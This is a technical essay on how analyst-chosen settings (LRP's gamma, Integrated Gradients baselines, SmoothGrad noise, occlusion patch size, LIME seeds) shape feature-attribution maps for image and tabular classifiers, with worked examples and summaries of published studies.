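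Whether a value of γ is too low depends heavily on the network. For Swin-V2-Tiny, a transformer, Binder and colleagues give γ = 10 as an example of a value that is too low and γ = 1,000 as an appropriate one. Pahde and colleagues tested values only up to 10, which may have been sensible for VGG-13 but would have missed the useful range for the transformer. One likely reason low values work poorly is that the gamma rule can divide by a number close to zero when negative contributions outweigh positive ones. With contributions of +3 and −3.2 and γ = 0.1, the denominator is 3.3 − 3.2 = 0.1, and the two inputs receive 33 and −32. A larger γ makes near-zero denominators rarer.

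A larger γ also moves the rule towards α = 1, β = 0, which loses the distinction between classes, and a deletion test may not reveal the loss. In a picture with a single object, removing that object lowers the score of the correct class even if the map would look the same for another class. On VGG-16, the setting whose maps barely depended on the class still scored 0.35 for faithfulness, against 0.36 and 0.38 for the composites. An analyst who tuned γ by deletion alone could therefore choose a setting that scores well but produces almost the same map for every class. Pictures with two objects, such as the cat and the dog, would expose this, because the analyst can remove what each class's map marks and check that the score for that class falls.

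## The baseline in Integrated Gradients

For a linear model, LRP scores a feature by its weight times its value, which amounts to comparing the feature with zero. Integrated Gradients makes the comparison explicit. The analyst supplies a second input, the baseline, and the method explains the difference between the model's outputs for the two inputs.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced Integrated Gradients to fix a fault in the plain gradient. A network's output often stops changing once a feature is strong enough, and its gradient is then zero even though the feature mattered. In the paper's example, the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would give x no credit for the output of 1.

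Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, then multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here F is the model's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The average slope is ½ and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points.

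People assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. Most networks can't run with a pixel missing, so Integrated Gradients needs a baseline value to put in its place.

### Completeness leaves the baseline open

The scores add up to the difference between the two outputs, F(x) − F(x′). Sundararajan and colleagues call this property completeness, and it follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. It holds for every baseline, so an analyst cannot use it to choose one.

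The model f = 2a + 3b outputs 3 for the input a = 0, b = 1. Its gradient is 2 for a and 3 for b everywhere, so the scores are 2(0 − a′) for a and 3(1 − b′) for b, where a′ and b′ are the baseline values.

| Baseline (a′, b′) | Output at the baseline | Score of a | Score of b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 0) | 2 | −2 | 3 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

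The model and the input are the same in each row, but the attribution to a is 0, −2 or −1 depending on the baseline. The attributions in each row sum to 3 minus the output at the baseline.

The method's other axioms don't help choose a baseline either. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that, among methods that follow a single path, only the straight line always gives interchangeable features equal scores. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four new sets of axioms that single out the method. These results concern how to divide the difference between two outputs among the features once someone has chosen the baseline.

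### What a black baseline cannot credit

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. A black pixel in the input then has xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0, so its score is zero whatever the gradients are. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this with a photograph of a killer whale, where the attribution map leaves out the black parts of the animal. It also gives a medical example: if a patient's blood sugar were 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros would give blood sugar no part in a prediction of high risk.

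A white baseline gives white pixels a score of 0, just as a black baseline does for black pixels. For example, a simple detector of dark objects on bright backgrounds could be f = (1 − p)q, where p is the brightness of a pixel on the object and q that of a pixel on the background. For a black object on white, p = 0 and q = 1, so the output is 1. With a black baseline, the background pixel gets a score of 1 and the object pixel gets 0. With a white baseline, the scores are reversed. Neither attribution map shows that the output depends on both pixels.

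Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the model's score at the baseline is close to zero. An all-black and an all-white picture both pass this check, since f is 0 for each. So developers can't use the check to choose between these baselines, even when the two give opposite explanations.

The baseline can also change the sign of a score. Sundararajan and colleagues applied the method, with a black baseline, to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The inside of each lesion got negative scores and the rim got positive ones, and they concluded that the network focuses on the boundary. But if darkening the inside of a lesion makes the network more confident of disease, the gradient there is negative. With a black baseline, the method multiplies that gradient by the pixel's brightness, which is positive, so the score is negative. With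 a white baseline, it would multiply the gradient by the pixel's brightness minus that of white, which is negative. If the gradient stayed negative along the path from white to the image, the inside of the lesion would get positive scores and count as evidence of disease.

### Blur, noise, distance and averages

Sturmfels and colleagues go through several replacements for the constant colour, each of which fixes one problem and brings another.

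The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to whichever end of the brightness scale is further from its actual value, so no pixel can match its baseline. However, the result resembles a high-contrast negative of the photograph, so it still contains a lot of information about the picture and represents missing information poorly. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) adds that this choice gives the analyst no control over the model's output at the baseline.

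A blurred copy of the picture is closer to most people's idea of missing information. But blurring hardly changes pixels that resemble their neighbours, so smooth areas get little credit and fine detail gets a lot. A random noise baseline avoids this bias, although some pixels will match it by chance and lose their credit. Averaging over many noise images reduces that effect. In the detector above, averaging the attributions from the black and white baselines would give each pixel 0.5, which is fairer than either result alone.

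Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, average over real examples instead. Their method, expected gradients, draws baselines at random from the training data and computes

EGᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ],

where the average runs over both the baselines x′ and random positions α on the line. They say that this eliminates a setting. It would be more accurate to say that it exchanges one for another, because the analyst must now choose which collection to draw from and how many draws to make. Sturmfels, who worked on both papers, asks with his co-authors whether choosing a distribution merely postpones the problem.

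Erion and colleagues did test expected gradients by editing inputs. On synthetic data with correlated features, it beat Integrated Gradients on 17 of 18 benchmarks (p = 0.00007). Most margins were around 2%, and the largest was 7%. The p-value overstates the evidence because it treats the benchmarks as independent trials, when they are variations on one procedure (keep or remove features, by positive, negative or absolute score, with three ways of masking).

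*Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) objects that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of "irrelevant background". The same objection would have applied to a map that marked the watermark in the horse photographs.

### Comparing baselines by eye and by ablation

Sturmfels and colleagues looked at maps from these baselines for Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier, and found that training data, Gaussian noise and blur all gave reasonable-looking results. They warned, as Jacovi and Goldberg did, that judging maps by how reasonable they look assumes the network learned what people expect it to.

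They demonstrated the problem with pictures of handwritten digits. In each picture they set a patch in the top left corner to a brightness of 255 × y/9, where y is the digit, so the patch revealed the digit. A network trained on these pictures reached over 99% accuracy. They then compared a map from expected gradients with one from an edge detector, which did not use the network. The edge detector's map traced the digit and looked better. The expected gradients map highlighted the corner, and removing the patch confirmed that the network relied heavily on it.

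For the digit 0, the formula makes the corner patch black. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline would therefore assign no attribution to the corner in those pictures, even though the network identifies a 0 by the dark corner. The map could still highlight the strokes of the digit, so few people would suspect a fault.

To compare baselines without relying on taste, Sturmfels and colleagues ran a deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified pictures. Training data and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. Blur did equally well when the test replaced pixels with blurred ones, and they wondered whether uniform noise would also do better if the test replaced pixels with noise. In another version of the test, they removed a box around the map's centre of mass. All the baselines then performed alike and only slightly better than random scores, perhaps because most photographs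 have the object in the middle. Sturmfels and colleagues did not name a best baseline.

### Moving the zero point

A baseline of zeros also depends on an arbitrary choice of how to code the data. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They built a second network for the same digits with 1 subtracted from every pixel, giving values from −1 to 0. To compensate, they changed only the constants in the first layer, from b to b − w·m, where w is a neuron's weights and m is the shift. The two networks had identical weights, gradients and outputs, and both were 98.3% accurate.

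The plain gradient gave the same map for both networks, but LRP and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros did not. Zero means black in the first network's input and white in the second's. When Kindermans and colleagues defined the baseline as the smallest pixel value in the data, it was black for both networks and the Integrated Gradients maps matched.

They then added patterns instead of a single number. With a checkerboard, every baseline they tried for Integrated Gradients failed, and the checkerboard's boxes showed up in the maps. They also made a shift from a hand-drawn cat, limited to 0.3 in either direction so that the digit stayed visible. The resulting maps showed the cat as the reason for recognising the digit.

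In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) require that a feature's score not depend on its units or zero point, provided that the analyst converts the baseline as well. If a model's temperature input changes from Celsius to Fahrenheit, a baseline of 0 °C has to become 32 °F. Integrated Gradients meets this requirement, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves this for the older cost-sharing method that Integrated Gradients is based on. Adding the checkerboard or the cat to the baseline as well as to the inputs would therefore have left the maps unchanged.

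The experiment therefore shows a danger of fixed numerical defaults more than a flaw in the formula. If a program subtracts the average colour from a picture before passing it to the network, a baseline of zeros represents that average colour, not black. A reader told only that an analyst used "a zero baseline" may not know what the picture was compared with.

### Baselines for tables

Zero has even less natural meaning in a table, where it may be the code for one of four categories. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six baselines using Integrated Gradients and three other attribution methods. Their five datasets ranged from 11 columns of personal information about criminal defendants to 561 columns of motion-sensor readings. They scored the results with a deletion test that replaced features with random noise and tracked the model's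 F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

Every method was very sensitive to the baseline. Constant, blurred and Gaussian baselines and averages over training records generally did well. Uniform noise and the maximum-distance baseline (here the most distant record) often did little or no better than a random baseline. Uniform noise had been among the best for photographs, so success on images doesn't carry over to tables. On a set of credit-card transactions, though, all the baselines did equally well.

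Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. This fits the training average but not the Gaussian baseline, which they centred on the record being explained. The constant baseline may have done well because they first rescaled the continuous columns to an average of zero. If the constant was zero, it represented an average record.

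Average baselines can also miss the importance of features whose values are close to average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) points out that a person of average height gets no credit for height. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) found the same pattern in a simple chaotic weather model, where all the variables seemed unimportant near the centre of the system, which is close to the average state used as the baseline.

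### How black became the default

Sundararajan and colleagues gave three reasons for using a black image as the baseline: the network's score for it is near zero, it shows no objects, and it may give "cleaner visualizations" of edges. They acknowledged that an image of random noise also shows no objects, so appearance is the only reason they gave that favours black over noise. That doesn't mean they tried many baselines and kept the one that looked best, and anyone can check that the black image's score is near zero.

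Their reasoning for text was different. They used a vector of zeros in place of each word, although no word has that vector. Training tends to give unimportant words small vectors, so a word's vector approaches zero as the word becomes less important. This argument is based on how the model works, so readers can assess it without looking at an attribution map.

Later users seem to have followed convention. Sarpong and Commey report that many implementations use zero as the default baseline, and that this default is often pathological. *GANMEX*, a 2021 paper on choosing baselines with image generators, says researchers typically treat the choice as "an afterthought". Haug and colleagues note that the open-source packages let users set their own baseline. As with the preset rules for LRP, someone who accepts the default may be using a setting that was chosen partly for how the explanations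 looked.

### "Compared with what?"

Defenders of the method can accept all these differences and deny that they are a problem, because changing the baseline changes the question, and different questions have different correct answers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) traces this idea to research which found that people explaining things to each other answer "Why P rather than Q?" even when nobody mentions Q.

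*The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) develops this view. Taly was also one of the inventors of Integrated Gradients. In one example, a model recommends all male job applicants and no others. Being male raises a man's score by 0.10 compared with the actual pool of applicants, which is 90% men, and by 0.50 compared with an imaginary pool that is half men. Both figures are right, and neither comparison gives any credit to lifting ability, which the model ignores. But an auditor who saw only the 0.10 might think the model barely relied on sex.

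Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) give the most convincing demonstration in *Carefully choose the baseline*. They trained a network on climate simulations to estimate the global average temperature, excluding natural fluctuations, from a map of one year's temperatures. For a simulated 2022, the network estimated 15.4 °C. They explained this estimate using four different baselines.

| Baseline | Network's output there | Difference to explain | Areas with most of the credit |
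|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, north Pacific |

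With a baseline of zero, the map mainly shows that the tropics are warm, while a nineteenth-century baseline reveals which regions the network uses to detect global warming. The simulated 2025 had a strong El Niño pattern in the tropical Pacific, but that area received little attribution in the maps, which a viewer would not have guessed from the temperatures. This suggests that the network had learned to ignore the pattern as a natural fluctuation.

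This is a good defence of those maps because each comparison has a meaning that doesn't depend on the map it produces. It does not justify trying five baselines on a horse picture and keeping the one that marks the horse, because the analyst then chooses the comparison for the map it produces. The defence also fails if readers aren't told the baseline, and Mamalakis and colleagues say that geoscientists who use these methods typically don't discuss it.

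Many baselines also set up a comparison that nobody would ask about. Explaining why the network saw a horse rather than random noise has little use, and the network's output for noise may be arbitrary because it never trained on noise. Its output for the zero map in the climate study may be arbitrary for the same reason, since the training data contained no world at 0 °C everywhere. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* warns that even an average can be a state that never occurs.

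The right comparison is harder to determine for classifiers. Mamalakis and colleagues think that a single baseline that contains no information and favours no class should suffice. But the dark-object detector gave the same neutral output for the black baseline and the white one, and the two maps still disagreed completely.

Finally, two analysts can agree on the question and still get different answers. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. A method that changes the numbers from their baseline values to their input values one at a time, and averages over both orders, gives each number half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference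 for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

### Newer baselines and paths

Some recent work tries to derive the baseline from the model. In *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) call an input neutral when a two-class model gives each class a probability of 50%. Their baseline is the neutral point closest to the input being explained, chosen from those that resemble the training data. They tested this only on synthetic data, the most complex being simulated brain images with 5,290 pixels. They checked that their search found the 50% boundary in the same place as two other methods, and that the resulting attribution scores were all positive, as they had predicted.

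The construction makes the scores positive, so positive scores are not evidence that the baseline is right. In a linear classifier, the shortest way to the boundary changes each feature in proportion to its weight, so each feature's score is proportional to its weight squared. For the model 2a + 3b, the scores of a and b would have a ratio of 4 to 9 for every input. The map is useful for showing the smallest change that would undo the decision, but because no score can be negative, it can't show which features of a particular input counted against the predicted class.

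Wang, Fredrikson and Datta (2021), in *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal*, had already tried something similar with photographs, using as the baseline the closest altered copy that the network classified differently. They called their maps more accurate because the maps agreed better with boxes that people had drawn around the objects. This is a localisation score, and it has the same weakness as in the tests of LRP. Sundararajan and colleagues had warned against baselines of roughly this kind, because a tiny, carefully designed alteration can leave its own traces in the map.

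Other researchers keep the baseline and change the path. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) brings in the least important features first, and notes less noise outside the pot in its illustration of a flower pot. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) brings in broad shapes before fine detail. It compares the paths on 500 ImageNet pictures by DiffID, the insertion score minus the deletion score (higher is better).

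| Path | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |
| Spectral | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 |

By this measure, which uses no human labels, the default baseline is the worst of the three for ordinary Integrated Gradients. Using a blurred copy of the input instead nearly doubles the score. This is some evidence that the conventional baseline makes maps less faithful, although the test's own replacement values may favour a baseline that matches them.

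The same figures show that a default baseline can exaggerate a new method's advantage. The spectral path leads the straight line by 0.189 with a baseline of zeros but by only 0.010 with a blurred one, and the guided path comes first when the baseline is the average colour. *FRInGe* (2026), which proposes another path, describes earlier attempts to reduce the dependence on a single baseline by averaging over several, building sets of them or weighting the candidates. A fair comparison would let each method use the baseline that works best for it, chosen on pictures not used in the final test.

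## Noise level, patch size and random seed in smoothing and occlusion methods

Expected gradients averages over many baselines, while SmoothGrad averages over slightly altered copies of the picture. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) introduced SmoothGrad, in the paper *SmoothGrad*, to remove the speckle from plain gradient maps, in which scattered pixels get high scores for no visible reason. They suspected that the class score has many tiny ripples, so its slope at one point is a poor guide to how the network behaves nearby. To check this, they moved in small steps from a photograph to a copy that looked the same to a person. The network gave the correct class at every step, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated sharply.

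SmoothGrad therefore adds random noise to the picture, computes the gradient map, repeats this with fresh noise and averages the results:

M̂(x) = (1/n) Σₖ M(x + εₖ), with each εₖ drawn from N(0, σ²).

Here M is the plain gradient map, n is the number of noisy copies and σ is the noise level, usually given as a percentage of the range from the darkest to the brightest pixel value. The analyst has to choose n and σ.

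### Noise levels chosen by eye

Smilkov and colleagues chose SmoothGrad's noise level and number of noisy copies by looking at maps, because they considered measuring a map's quality an unsolved problem. In pictures of gazelles, they thought noise of 10% to 20% balanced sharpness against the structure of the original picture, but they noticed that the best level varied from picture to picture. They saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. They then inspected a random sample of 200 pictures and found SmoothGrad's maps more "visually coherent" than those from the plain gradient or Integrated Gradients, meaning, for example, that the highlights fell only on the object, not the background.

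The stated criterion here is plausibility, and a faithful map of the watermark classifier would have failed it. Smilkov and colleagues also looked at whether maps for two objects in the same picture differed, which is a better reason to prefer a setting. They wrote that the speckle might be a faithful description of a network that relies on scattered pixels, and that their theory about ripples needed more evidence.

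Later researchers mostly kept the recommended settings. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that these settings rest on qualitative experiments. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) used 50 copies and 15% noise. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) credits SmoothGrad with maps that are "more aligned with human expectations". *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) also smooths its maps with SmoothGrad but concedes that nobody knows whether the noise this removes reflects real features of the model.

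A less visible choice is how to handle noise that pushes a pixel out of the valid range. If brightness runs from 0 to 1 and the noise level is 0.15, a pixel at 0.95 will exceed 1 in about 37% of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these out-of-range inputs leave extra noise in the map, and adapts the sampling to reduce it. The textbook instead advises keeping every copy within the valid range.

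### From scores to a picture

Smilkov and colleagues found that how scores are converted into colours greatly affects the impression a map gives. They discuss three choices.

One choice is whether to show signed scores or absolute values. For handwritten digits, which are always white on black, they thought the sign was informative. For ImageNet, they found that absolute values gave "clearer pictures". They suggested this was because a dark ball on a bright background has a negative gradient and a white ball on a dark background has a positive one, although both are evidence for a ball. This is sensible, but they reported the clearer pictures first and then offered it as a possible explanation.

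They also capped extreme scores at the 99th percentile. Without a cap, a few pixels with very large gradients can leave the rest of the map almost black. In a 224 by 224 pixel image, the cap gives about 500 pixels the same top colour. It hardly changes the ranking of the pixels, so it affects what readers notice much more than it affects a deletion test. Taking absolute values does change the ranking, because a pixel with a strongly negative gradient moves from the bottom to the top.

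The last choice is whether to multiply the map by the picture, which makes the map simpler and sharper. Smilkov and colleagues warned that the sharpness may come from the picture itself. A black and white edge in the picture can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none, and black pixels disappear from the map, as they do with a black baseline. Their paper shows maps with and without the multiplication so readers can compare them.

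### Hiding parts of the picture

Other methods hide part of the picture and run the classifier again. In sliding-patch occlusion, the analyst covers a square with grey, records how far the class probability falls, then moves the square along and repeats. The settings are the patch's size, its colour and the length of each step. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) used a 29 by 29 pixel patch and moved it three pixels at a time. For a 224 by 224 pixel picture, this produces a 66 by 66 map, which they enlarged to the picture's original size.

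LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are irregular groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies of the picture, each with a random selection of superpixels greyed out. It then fits a linear model that predicts the class probability from which superpixels are visible, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each superpixel's coefficient is its score. The defaults are 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies. Fifty superpixels allow about 10¹⁵ combinations, so 1,000 copies are a tiny sample, and the random seed that selects them is also a setting.

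Meaningful Perturbation searches for the smallest blur that destroys the classification. It uses a mask m, whose value at each location runs from 0 (leave alone) to 1 (blur fully), and minimises

λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂TV(m) + f(x̄),

where f(x̄) is the class probability of the blurred picture, averaged over small shifts. The first term penalises large masks, and the second penalises ragged ones. The analyst must choose both weights, the blur radius (usually 10), the size of the shifts, the resolution of the mask (28 by 28), the number of steps (300) and a starting mask. The original method starts from a circle large enough to suppress 99% of the class score. Bansal and colleagues object that this favours ImageNet, where the object is usually in the middle. The penalty on ragged masks also favours the kind of map that people like, whatever the classifier relies on.

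All three methods assume that grey or blur removes information. Agarwal and Nguyen tested this by filling in the bird's outline in 1,000 photographs and running another classifier on the results. It identified the bird correctly in 92.3% of the original photographs, 26.4% of those with the bird blurred, 13.3% with it greyed out and 8.9% with it replaced by a plausible background from a generative model. In a separate set of 2,000 pictures, blurring the whole picture still left an average probability of 0.32 for the correct class. For some pictures, then, no blur mask of this strength can lower the class probability as far as Meaningful Perturbation requires.

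Grey fill also adds information. The classifier labelled about a fifth of LIME's greyed copies "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" or "hen-of-the-woods" (a mushroom), regardless of what the original picture showed. The probability of the original class was often near zero in every copy. That left LIME with little but chance variation to fit, which helps explain why its maps depend on the seed.

Agarwal and Nguyen found that painted backgrounds made all three methods less sensitive to their settings on most measures, though they tested a simplified version of Meaningful Perturbation. Deletion scores, where lower is better, also improved. On ImageNet, grey-patch occlusion scored 0.200, barely better than a random map (0.208), while the painted version scored 0.177. On Places365, a collection of scenes, the grey patch scored 0.256, worse than a random map (0.215), while the painted version scored 0.194.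 The painting model is itself another setting, and it fills gaps based on patterns in the photographs it was trained on.

### The SAM study

Bansal and colleagues measured how much such settings matter, using occlusion, LIME, Meaningful Perturbation, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, the plain gradient and the gradient times the input. They explained 1,735 ImageNet pictures that four classifiers all got right. Two of the classifiers were ordinary GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 networks. The other two had the same designs but were adversarially trained to ignore small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. This made them more robust but less accurate, with ResNet-50's accuracy on the full validation set falling from 75.6% to 56.3%.

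They compared maps by rank correlation, edge directions and structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and pattern and equals 1 for identical maps. They scored each map by deletion, insertion and its error in locating the object that people had marked. The table gives their results for the ordinary ResNet-50. The figure after each ± is the typical spread for a single picture as the setting changes.

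| Setting varied | SSIM | Localisation error (lower is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, number of copies | 0.79 | 0.26 ± 0.11 | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.20 ± 0.04 |
| Occlusion, patch of 52 to 54 pixels | 0.96 | 0.46 ± 0.12 | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.02 |
| Occlusion, patch of 5 to 53 pixels | 0.82 | 0.42 ± 0.28 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.48 ± 0.15 |
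| LIME, random seed | 0.56 | 0.30 ± 0.16 | 0.18 ± 0.03 | 0.72 ± 0.04 |
| Meaningful Perturbation, random seed | 0.72 | 0.27 ± 0.19 | 0.21 ± 0.05 | 0.62 ± 0.06 |

Changing the patch size by one pixel left the occlusion maps looking almost the same but changed the localisation error by about 0.12, a quarter of its average. An analyst who tunes the patch size to match marked objects can therefore reduce the error substantially without learning anything more about the classifier.

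SmoothGrad has the lowest localisation error in the table, narrowly ahead of Meaningful Perturbation, but by far the lowest insertion score, where higher is better. On the ordinary GoogLeNet, it is second best at locating objects and again last on insertion, scoring 0.16 when the other methods scored between 0.41 and 0.58. Researchers had chosen SmoothGrad's settings for highlights on the object, and the method marked the object well but did poorly on insertion, a test that ignores human labels.

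However, the comparison may be unfair to SmoothGrad. Insertion gives higher scores to maps made of solid regions, because a classifier can recognise a patch of fur more easily than the same number of scattered pixels. Bansal and colleagues also seem to have kept the sign of the gradients, which would rank strongly negative pixels last instead of near the top.

One experiment showed the problem with choosing a patch size by using pictures of a tennis ball on a blank background, where the classifier could use only the ball. For a ball 19 pixels wide, larger patches made the marked area grow well beyond the ball. For a ball 84 pixels wide, patches of 5, 17 and 29 pixels produced blank maps, because none of them hid enough of the ball to change the classifier's answer. The right patch size depends on the size of whatever the classifier relies on, which is what the analyst wants to find out. An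 analyst who chooses a patch size to suit the visible object is therefore assuming that the classifier relies on that object.

Meaningful Perturbation's maps could also depend on when the analyst stopped the search. The search settled within about ten steps for the robust classifiers, but the mask could keep fluctuating for the ordinary ones. A larger blur radius made the maps more scattered for the ordinary ResNet-50 and smoother for its robust version. A radius chosen to smooth one classifier's maps may therefore make another's more scattered.

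### Why averages look stable

Bansal and colleagues also asked which settings affect accuracy most. They write in their introduction that some cause up to ten times more variation than others, but their results include much larger ratios. For insertion scores, changing the number of superpixels in LIME caused 130.5 times as much variation as changing the seed. In Meaningful Perturbation, changing the number of steps caused 74 times as much variation as changing the seed, and changing the blur radius caused 16.6 times as much.

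These ratios understate the seed's effect on individual maps because, to compare settings, Bansal and colleagues averaged each accuracy score over all the pictures before measuring how much it varied. The table shows that LIME's maps for one picture had an average similarity of only 0.56 across seeds. A new seed makes some maps better and others worse, and these changes cancel in the average. If they were independent, a spread of 0.16 for a single picture would shrink to 0.16/√1735, or about 0.004. Changing the number of superpixels shifts the scores of many pictures in the same direction, so the shifts do not cancel.

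A paper can report a nearly constant average over several seeds even when the map each user sees for a particular image changes with the seed. The usual statistics also won't show that an analyst re-ran LIME until the map looked right. For a single explanation, changing the seed is as good a way to get the expected answer as changing any other setting.

Across the settings in the table and the three accuracy scores, explanations of the adversarially trained classifiers varied 2.4 times less on average than those of the ordinary ones. The exceptions were mostly in methods that hide large pieces of the image. With patches from 5 to 53 pixels, ResNet-50's maps were more alike for the ordinary version (0.82) than for the robust one (0.69). Bansal and colleagues suggest that training against small pixel changes does not protect against a missing square.

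### When a smoothed map resembles another model's

Bansal and colleagues' comparison between models bears most directly on faithfulness. They compared SmoothGrad maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 with the plain gradient map of the robust ResNet-50 for the same picture. As they increased the number of noisy copies to 800, the similarity rose to as much as about 1.4 times that of the ordinary model's plain gradient. The trend held on all three similarity measures, and also for GoogLeNet and its robust version. Guided backpropagation raised the average similarity for ResNet-50 from 0.239 to 0.377. The researchers concluded that cleaning up a map can mislead, because it makes one model's explanation look like that of "a completely different classifier".

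Removing noise would produce the same rise, so the rise does not by itself show that the smoothed map describes the wrong model, which would be a serious problem. Suppose the ordinary model's gradient map consists of a signal plus unrelated noise of equal variance. The noise lowers the map's correlation with any other map by a factor of √2, so averaging the noise away would raise the correlation by the same factor, about 1.41, without altering the signal. SSIM is not a plain correlation, so the match with the reported figure is partly luck, but the example shows that a rise of this size can occur without any loss of faithfulness.

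It also matters that they changed the number of noisy copies and kept the noise level fixed. Going from the plain gradient to 50 copies changes what the map measures, but going from 50 to 800 only gives a more precise estimate of the same average. The two models are also less different than the phrase suggests. They share a design and a set of labels, and both classified all these pictures correctly, so they may well use some of the same features.

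Ye and Farnia (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found a rise of almost the same size and read it as a benefit. They trained two ResNet-50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet pictures and compared their maps for the same test pictures. Smoothing with 15% noise raised the average SSIM from 0.163 to 0.227, again by a factor of 1.4, and doubled the overlap between the 500 highest-scoring pixels. If a researcher wants to learn about the subject of the pictures, such as which part of the retina shows anaemia, the map should not depend on which half of the data trained the network. (The effect was weaker between some designs. For two recent ones, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, smoothing left the SSIM of gradient maps at 0.201.)

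Neither experiment can show whether the maps share a signal or only a smooth look. To find out, one would compare the smoothed map with something it should not resemble, such as the robust model's map for a different picture or the output of an edge detector. If those similarities also rose by 1.4, the smooth look would be the more likely explanation. There is already reason to suspect this explanation for guided backpropagation, because its maps can stay much the same when the network's weights are random.

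Smoothing can also be justified without appealing to how the map looks. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves that SmoothGrad's average equals the explanation given by a version of LIME with continuous noise. It also proves a limit on how fast the map can change as the picture changes, and doubling the noise halves that limit. Similar pictures therefore get similar explanations, but, as with LRP, a stable map is not necessarily faithful.

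Ye and Farnia found that more noise also takes the map further from the plain gradient, and they call this a loss of fidelity. Whether it makes the map less faithful depends on what the map is meant to describe. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, show that SmoothGrad gives exactly the plain gradient of another model, namely the original with its output averaged over noisy inputs:

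E[∇f(x + ε)] = ∇E[f(x + ε)].

The one-input model f(x) = x + 0.02 sin(100x) illustrates the difference between the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. Its output rises steadily, with a ripple of at most 0.02 in either direction. The gradient is 1 + 2 cos(100x), which swings between −1 and 3. With noise of σ = 0.05, the ripple contributes almost nothing to the average, so SmoothGrad gives about 1. This is the better estimate of the effect per unit of moving x from 0.2 to 0.8, but for a change of 0.001 the plain gradient is right and SmoothGrad can have the wrong sign.

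The second question matters a great deal when comparing the ordinary and the robust ResNet-50. The ordinary network is vulnerable to tiny changes that adversarial training has made the robust one ignore. The rank correlation between gradient maps from before and after noise was added was about 36 times as high for a robust network as for its ordinary counterpart. Smoothing averages away the behaviour in which the two models differ most. Two similar smoothed maps are therefore some evidence that the models use the same regions, but no evidence that they are equally robust. Consistent with this, Ye and Farnia recommend less smoothing for finding out why a model made a mistake and more for studying the phenomenon in the data.

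### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested smoothing with a stricter deletion test. In an ordinary deletion test, the network's output may fall because the altered pictures are unlike any it trained on. They therefore removed the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test picture and trained new networks on the altered data. If the new networks' accuracy fell sharply, the missing pixels had probably carried useful information.

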